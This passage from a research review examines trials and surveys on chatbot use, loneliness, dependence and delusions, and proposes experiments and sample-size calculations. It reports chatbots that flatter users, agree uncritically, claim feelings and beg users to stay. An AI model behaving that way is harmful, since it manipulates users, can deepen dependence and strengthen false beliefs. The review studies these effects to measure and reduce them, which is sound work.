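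The same report describes some differences between groups among people with equal amounts of use, for example less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text. This comparison can mislead because the assigned version may affect how long people use the chatbot. If all sorts of people talk for an hour but only very lonely people type for an hour, heavy voice users will look less lonely than heavy text users even if voice does nothing for loneliness. The finding of no significant effects is therefore safer to rely on.

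On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether it caused either change. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days. Of the 2,539 people who joined the study, 39% completed it.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whom people want to talk to. Over the four weeks, only participants whose conversations with ChatGPT were personal came to prefer AI more, and people less, for personal conversations. Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After five minutes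 with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. A preference for AI could become harmful if people act on it and lose friends.

### Trials of warmer and more agreeable chatbots

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied how much a chatbot's behavior encouraged a relationship with the user, tested one theory of how dependence might develop. The theory comes from addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it because people sometimes keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than users of the cold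 ones.

Kirk and colleagues also compared people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot, as many users of companion chatbots do, with people who discussed politics with a cold one. In the first group, one extra person in 11 came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern is only a weak sign of dependence. It also means that if companies choose between versions of a chatbot by asking people's opinions after one conversation, they will overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm version a month later.

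Agreeable chatbots may change how people feel about other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with others.

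Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company became less satisfying by comparison, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. However, they did not randomise the gap, and people who are unhappy with their friends may also rate those friends as less understanding. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that making a friend or relative understand the same problem would take more effort (d = 0.18).

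Smaller trials have compared companions with other activities. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. According to De Freitas, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports on the students who texted daily with a companion or another student. After two weeks, the companion had done no more for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Neither trial found harm, but the results give lonely people little reason to choose a companion.

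### What happens when people stop using AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness if scores follow a bell curve. The two-week group also saw others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations). Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

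Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. However, everyone knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing friends. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%). If they were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would overstate the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to allow for this.

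The result fits poorly with theories that attribute harm to an emotional tie. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection accounted for only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants said that without AI they had asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. A chatbot can replace such small contacts even if the person doesn't confide in it or care about it.

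The trial also casts doubt on the explanation that heavy users in the study by Fang and colleagues did worse because long hours with ChatGPT make people lonely. If so, those who used it most each day should have benefited most from stopping, but they did not (β = 0.002). People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had replaced more of their old habits.

Companion users may be different. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more at the start tended to use it more at the end, and heavier use at the end went with less time spent with people and lower well-being. The links were small. The coefficient was −.17 from intensity of use to in-person contact and .14 from contact to well-being. Their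 product is about −.02, so a user whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route.

Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they could not tell which changed first or whether all three shared a cause. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* covers another year-long survey, of 2,149 people, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. Folk and Dunn also suspect that easy conversations with AI replace more rewarding ones with people, but a survey cannot test this as directly as the experiment in which people gave up AI.

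### Why a risk factor is not a harm

Trials of this size can easily miss rare, severe harms. In one American lawsuit, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. If an event this serious happened to one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have an 82% chance of including no cases. Trials also usually recruit adults and monitor their safety. Some researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in chatbot conversations, which they can study on a much larger scale.

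*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the lawsuit and proposes a classification of what happens in companion chats. It separates emotional overreliance, which concerns how someone uses a chatbot, from relational harm, which concerns the consequences. Forms of overreliance include compulsive use, exclusive reliance on the chatbot and handing over important decisions to it. Harm may affect the user's state of mind, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. For example, a woman who asks her companion chatbot every night whether to leave her husband shows overreliance, and she experiences relational harm if she stops speaking to her sister because the chatbot advised it.

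The researchers applied this scheme to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 conversations therefore showed signs of overreliance without visible harm.

The 60 users may still have been harmed. A transcript would show that a friend had stopped calling only if the user brought it up. Many of the records were also very short, so they were unlikely to show harm that takes months to develop. Among the 63 people whose messages had usable dates, the median history covered 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours.

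In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft look only at the chatbot's side of the conversation. They built detectors for eight kinds of reply. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. The others are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping to invade someone's privacy. Averaged across the eight, the best detector found 76% of the replies that a human annotator had labelled, and 86% of its detections were correct.

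An invented example shows why such a detection should not count as a case of harm. In a group of 1,000 users, 100 have a chatbot that begs them to stay, which doubles their risk of dependence from 1% to 2%. Two of those 100 become dependent, as do nine of the other 900. Begging is a real risk factor, but 98% of the users who encounter it do not become dependent. A company could eliminate begging replies and still have most of its dependent users, because nine of the 11 never encountered one.

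In practice, the link between a chatbot's behaviour and harm is less certain than in this example. Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, but nobody has yet measured how much most of them raise the risk. Their detectors would help researchers measure this if the researchers could compare what chatbots wrote with how their users fared months later.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, count attachment to a chatbot as a harm in itself, because the user invests real feelings and the system has nothing at stake. Under that definition, no study could find a harmless attachment. Nguyen and colleagues instead accept that attachment can be meaningful without damaging the user, so studies can test whether it does damage. Ifländer and colleagues also propose harms that are easier to test, such as users growing less tolerant of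 friction in human relationships, or their partners and friends also being harmed.

### Can chatbots reinforce delusions?

Clinicians and journalists have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. These cases show what was said and sometimes that the delusion came after heavy use began, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chats from people who had suffered bad outcomes, in which the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages. Without the same figure for people who came to no harm, we can't tell from this analysis whether sycophancy is linked to bad outcomes.

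A simple calculation shows how agreement could strengthen a false belief in someone who reasons quite normally:

posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ,

where n is the number of times the chatbot agrees and L is how much more likely the user thinks agreement would be if the belief were true. A sycophantic chatbot agrees either way, so L should be 1 and the odds should not move. Suppose a man gives a 1% chance to the idea that his neighbours are spying on him, but treats each agreement as independent evidence with L = 2. After ten agreements the odds have risen from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, and he is 91% sure.

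This explanation requires only a listener who agrees too easily and a user who doesn't allow for that, so it would hold without a therapeutic relationship. A theory of attachment or epistemic trust would add to this explanation if L were larger for users who feel close to the chatbot, meaning that the same words convinced them more. No study described here has tested this in people with delusions.

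There is some evidence that chatbots shift beliefs in the general population. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used the warm versions for a month believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. But those versions claimed to have feelings, so users may simply have believed what they read. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people after one conversation about a conflict and found that the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than the neutral chatbot did.

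Akpinar and colleagues also ran their detectors on DelusionEval, a collection of personal conversations with language models. Risky replies followed one another far more often than they would have if each reply were independent of the last. This could happen because the chatbot builds on its own earlier claims or because the user keeps asking for more of the same.

### Parasocial relationships and problematic use

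Two non-clinical explanations compete with the clinical theories. One is the parasocial relationship, a one-sided tie like the one a viewer may feel with a television presenter who doesn't know her. *How AI Companionship Develops* applies this idea to companion chatbots, using a survey of 303 users to trace a path from how people think of the chatbot, through parasocial experience and engagement, to its effects on them.

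The idea explains fondness without assuming that the user is repeating an old relationship or seeking safety from a protector. It fits chatbots imperfectly because chatbots, unlike presenters, reply. It also doesn't imply harm, since millions of people are fond of presenters without being harmed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions shifted people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by about 14 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on emotional health over the month.

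Problematic-use models come from addiction research. Their questionnaires cover failed attempts to cut down, feeling bad without the product, and neglecting work and sleep because of it. These items concern harm directly, so they are more useful than a closeness scale for counting harmed users. They are less informative about causes, because a high score may come from habit alone, and people can form a habit without any relationship, as the word games show.

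The explanations lead to different questions about the same person. For example, a man might have talked to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening since the spring and seen less of his friends. A researcher who suspects a parasocial tie would ask how real the character seems to him and how well he thinks it knows him. One who suspects problematic use would ask whether he has tried to stop. If the companion is only taking up his evenings, a video game played for the same hours would reduce his time with friends just as much.

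## What studies would test these theories on chatbots?

Researchers can test whether a relationship with a chatbot changes people by running an experiment that varies one part of the relationship and keeps the rest the same. Surveys of people who already use chatbots can rarely show such an effect. Nobody appears to have run any of the four studies proposed here in full, but published trials have included parts of each.

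### Working alliance: vary warmth and agreed goals separately

Adults with mild or moderate depression would use a therapy chatbot for eight weeks. Researchers would randomly give half of them a warm chatbot and half a neutral one, then randomly assign people within each half to an agreed goal or a set programme. With an agreed goal, the chatbot would help the user choose something to work on in the first session and question a vague or self-defeating choice. In later sessions, it would explain how the exercises relate to that goal. With a set programme, it would offer the same exercises in a fixed order. Every week, participants would report their symptoms, any failed attempts to use the chatbot less, and anything they had neglected because of it.

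Bordin's theory predicts that symptoms will fall further with an agreed goal, whether the chatbot is warm or neutral. If people with an agreed goal report better agreement but recover no faster, that counts against the theory. The study would also test whether a bond without agreed goals is a risk, as suspected. If it is, users of the warm chatbot with the set programme should find it hardest to cut down. If they find it no harder than users of the warm chatbot with an agreed goal, the suspicion is wrong.

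Crossing two features in this way can reveal effects that a simpler trial would miss. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment that crossed sycophancy with a human-like manner. Sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot by about 0.76 points when it lacked the human-like manner, but by only about 0.22 points when it had that manner.

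Warmth is hard to separate from agreement. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering method before the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated critical replies as the least warm. To address this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions about tone, and had a second model remove leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies. The alliance study could do the same and then check the result with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which scores "uncritical agreement" separately. If users think the warm chatbot also agrees more uncritically, researchers cannot attribute the effects to warmth.

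Users may also undo the manipulation by asking a neutral chatbot to talk like a close friend. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Researchers also need to check that the alliance questionnaire measures the same thing across settings and over time. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* found that a reworded 12-item questionnaire measured the same thing in an internet programme without a clinician and in versions with support by text or video. It left open whether the scores are comparable with those for face-to-face therapists. Researchers could check whether scores for chatbots and therapists are comparable by randomly assigning people to text with one or the other, then running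 the same test on their answers. If a study gives the questionnaire weekly, each item must also mean the same in week eight as in week one. Stefens, Rondeel and colleagues (2022) examined this property across coaching sessions in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Working Alliance Inventory*.

The questionnaire may not separate all three parts of the alliance. In *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*, a version for internet treatment has only two scales, one for the bond and one for tasks and goals together. *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* describes a review of 66 studies of the Working Alliance Inventory, most of which lacked good evidence about what it measures. The proposed trial should therefore treat symptoms and dependence as its main outcomes and use alliance scores only to check that the groups differed as intended.

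### Attachment: interrupt access

Researchers would randomly give people either a chatbot with a relational style or a plain tool that does the same work equally well, such as planning the week and remembering commitments. After two months, when the novelty has worn off, a randomly chosen half of each group would lose access for a week. The extra distress from losing a relational chatbot would be

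E = (R_lost − R_kept) − (T_lost − T_kept),

where R is average distress in the chatbot groups and T is average distress in the tool groups. If distress on a 100-point scale were 40 and 25 with the chatbot and 32 and 24 with the tool, E would be 15 − 8 = 7.

Attachment theory predicts that E will be above zero, mainly because of people who had already turned to the chatbot when upset and acted more boldly when it was available. During the interruption, these people should seek comfort from someone close to them. The attachment explanation fails if people miss the tool as much as the chatbot, or if those earlier behaviors do not predict who is distressed.

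*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* notes that an unresponsive agent is also a broken one, so a user's distress may only be irritation. The comparison with the tool removes much of this problem. Researchers should also ask about sadness and annoyance separately, as De Freitas and colleagues did with mourning and disappointment. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) has a questionnaire with a separation anxiety scale, but fear of losing a chatbot is different from distress after losing it.

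A positive E could still mean only that people enjoy friendly software. To test this, researchers could give some of the interrupted chatbot users an unfamiliar chatbot that is just as warm. If the new one relieves them as much as getting the old one back, they were not attached to that particular chatbot. Following the same procedure, researchers could also move the record of past conversations from one agent to another, which biologists cannot do with animals. An exact copy with the same record would behave just like the original, so a user who still preferred the original could be responding only to a belief about which one it was.

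When people lose access to a chatbot, what they do instead matters as much as how they feel. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned families of autistic children to keep using a home robot or put it away. Of the 18 families who put it away, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or outdoor play, and nine described more screen time. Some chatbot users might likewise turn to a friend, and others to a different app.

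### Transference: give the chatbot a familiar character

Andersen's two-visit experiments need little change to work with a chatbot. On the first visit, participants would describe someone important to them and an acquaintance. On the second, they would read about a character and exchange messages with it. For some participants, the character would resemble the important person they described. As in the original experiments, researchers would pair each of these participants with someone who reads the same description but had written about somebody else. They would tell half the pairs that the character is software and half that it is a person.

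The main outcome would again be the memory effect, in which people fill gaps in the description with what they know about their own parent or partner. Participants would also rate how much they expect the character to accept them. If transference to software occurs, both effects should appear even when participants know the character is software. If the effects appear only when participants believe the character is a person, that would count against the analysts who think transference depends on the user alone.

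*Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues, 2016) describes a control that the chatbot version should keep, in which some participants meet a character based on an acquaintance they have described. This control is needed because people remember their own sentences better than other people's. In the original experiments, the memory effect was stronger for important people than for acquaintances. The character should also resemble the real person only slightly, because an obvious copy may invite comparison with the original, as the cloned voices may have done.

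In another experiment that Andersen and colleagues review, researchers told participants that a stranger resembled someone the participants liked or disliked, then had the two talk by phone. The strangers didn't know this, but judges who heard only their side of the call found them more pleasant when they had been described as resembling someone the participant liked. A chatbot that adapts to its user could change in the same way, so a woman who expects criticism might lead it to criticize her. Researchers should keep the character's replies fixed until after the memory test, then let the conversation run freely and have judges rate the chatbot's side.

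Researchers could test whether transference makes chatbots harmful by following the participants for a month. If it does, people whose chatbot character resembles someone from their own troubled relationship should become more distressed or dependent than the partners they are paired with, who talk to the same character. Finding no difference would count against the claim.

### Ruptures: disagree, then repair

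Researchers would randomly assign users of a therapy chatbot to one of four conversations in the third week of their course. Suppose a user says his friends have stopped inviting him because they despise him.

- The chatbot sympathises and does not question this.
- It questions his conclusion and moves on.
- It questions his conclusion, later asks how that felt, accepts its part in any misunderstanding and changes the next exercise with him.
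- It does not question his conclusion, but later asks how the conversation felt and offers to change the exercise.

The last group controls for the possibility that people like being asked. Researchers would also have to check that the disagreement caused some strain, since a user who isn't bothered by it has not had a rupture.

The theory predicts that participants will have fewer symptoms and drop out less often when a disagreement is repaired than when it is not. Finding no difference would count against the theory. Some clinicians make the stronger claim that a repaired rupture is better than no rupture. That claim would fail if the two groups without disagreement did as well as the group whose disagreement was repaired.

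Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, used a clinical manual for recognising ruptures to write 21 short scenarios that a trial could use. Three current language models identified the types of rupture well, but 22 mental health experts rated their repairs only moderately effective, partly because the models moved to problem-solving too soon. A trial that used such a model unchanged might find no benefit because the repairs were poor, so clinicians should approve the repairs first. Researchers could also test them in simulations like those in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026), where the session continues after the repair and the simulated client reacts to it.

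Users may leave a chatbot that disagrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbot styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The rupture trial must therefore analyze all participants in their assigned groups, even those who quit. Otherwise the results for the groups whose chatbot disagreed would cover only people who tolerated disagreement.

### Loneliness, severity and heavy use

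Differences between users could produce a misleading link between a chatbot relationship and harm. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, people with severe symptoms may both bond more and recover less, and users decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot.

| Difference | Random assignment | Usage logs | Within-person analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Makes groups equally lonely at the start, apart from chance | With repeated surveys, show whether use or loneliness rose first | Removes a person's usual loneliness, but not an unusually lonely week |
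| Symptom severity | Balances severity at the start | Show whether people with worse symptoms used the chatbot more | Removes usual severity, but not a relapse |
| Heavy use | Helps only if researchers randomise the amount of use | Replace unreliable memories of use | Removes stable habits, but not a change in circumstances |

Even good longitudinal surveys leave room for doubt. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use later, but use did not significantly predict connection.

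Logs matter because people misjudge or misreport what they do. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported spending much less time on it than the control group did. But the ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups.

Researchers cannot easily make people use a chatbot heavily, but they can send daily reminders to use it to a randomly chosen group of users. If the reminders add 20 minutes of use a day and raise loneliness by 0.04 standard deviations, the estimated effect is 0.04 / 20 = 0.002 standard deviations per extra daily minute. This estimate is valid only if the reminders affect loneliness solely by increasing use, and it applies to people who use the chatbot more when reminded.

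For weekly data, a simple within-person model is

y(i,t+1) = a(i) + b × (x(i,t) − x̄(i)) + c × y(i,t) + e,

where x is person i's use or alliance in week t, x̄ is that person's average, and y is loneliness or symptoms. The term a(i) absorbs everything stable about the person, and y(i,t) allows for how they already felt. Because b can still reflect a change in circumstances, it is stronger evidence when researchers have also randomised x.

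### How many participants?

For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% level, researchers need about

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. A study needs about 100 people to detect a correlation of .278 (z = .286), the one between alliance and outcome in human therapy. It needs about 1,850 to detect an effect of .065, the size of the within-person link between a better session and fewer symptoms, which is roughly 18 times as many people for an effect about four times smaller.

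Repeated measurement reduces that number considerably when the question is about changes within people. If each person supplies m usable pairs of consecutive ratings, the number of people needed is roughly

N = 7.84 × (τ² + 1/m) / β²,

where β is the average effect and τ is how much the effect varies from person to person. With β = .065:

| Usable pairs per person | Same effect in everyone (τ = 0) | Effects vary (τ = .15) |
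|---|---|---|
| 5 | 371 | 413 |
| 10 | 186 | 227 |
| 30 | 62 | 104 |

These figures assume that no ratings are missing and that errors are uncorrelated from week to week. If effects vary from person to person, collecting more ratings from each person cannot make up for having too few people. With τ = .15, a study would need at least about 42 people, even with unlimited ratings.

Repeated ratings help less when researchers compare randomised groups. Researchers need about 784 people in total to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two equal groups. Averaging eight weekly ratings that correlate .60 with one another reduces the required sample to about 510 people, since (1 + 7 × .60) / 8 = .65 and .65 × 784 ≈ 510.

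The attachment study and the alliance study's test of dependence need more people because each measures whether one difference is larger than another. Detecting an effect of the same size then takes four times the sample, or about 2,040 people with eight ratings each. If a fifth drop out, researchers would have to recruit about 2,550. That is ambitious but possible, since Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 for their main trial. An interruption of only a week allows fewer ratings, unless participants answer every day.

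### The ethics of making and breaking bonds

To test attachment, researchers have to encourage a bond or interfere with an existing one. Kirk and colleagues encouraged a bond in adults from the general population. Participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and received weekly information and a long debriefing at the end. They used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. But researchers should plan the final conversation carefully, because at the coldest setting, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

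Interrupting an existing relationship with a chatbot is riskier. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 times that companies changed or shut down chatbots that people used for companionship. Immediately afterwards, posts in the related Reddit communities expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking. A planned interruption should therefore be short and reversible, exclude people at risk of suicide, and let any participant regain access immediately and reach a human clinician.

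Warning participants before their access pauses protects them but may weaken the test. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they knew an interaction was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. As a compromise, researchers could tell participants when they join that access will pause for a week at some point, and then give them a day's notice. They could also vary the length of notice at random.

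These protections limit what a trial can show. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who would have missed it most. Finding no distress among healthy volunteers would not show that lonely teenagers are safe.

The other studies also carry risks. People assigned to the set programme should get the full version afterwards. No experiment should make a chatbot disagree with someone who reports abuse or is in danger. In the transference study, researchers should not recreate an abuser or someone who has recently died, and they should tell participants afterwards if the "person" was software.

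### What companies could learn from their own data

Companies could answer some of these questions without deliberately interrupting anyone's service. When a server fails for only some users, the rest provide a comparison group. The company could offer both groups a short survey asking whether they felt sad or merely annoyed, and whether they turned to a friend. If a company moves users to a new model in random order, it can compare those who have lost the old model with those who still have it.

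Outside researchers have to rely on public reactions. Do and colleagues included most changes only if they had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the average response in their study looks worse than the response to a typical change. Company records would also cover updates that drew little public reaction and users who never post.

Companies also test different versions of a chatbot on randomly chosen users. If one version is warmer, they could check whether, months later, its users return more often or talk later at night. They could also count replies that beg users to stay, using the detectors built by Akpinar and colleagues. On a large public collection of chats, a cheaper first filter left 97% fewer checks for a language model to do.

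Such records cannot show whether a user has stopped seeing friends or feels unable to quit. To find out, companies would have to ask a sample of users for permission to link their logs to repeated surveys, and keep contacting those who leave. They should also let independent researchers publish the results, including any evidence of harm.
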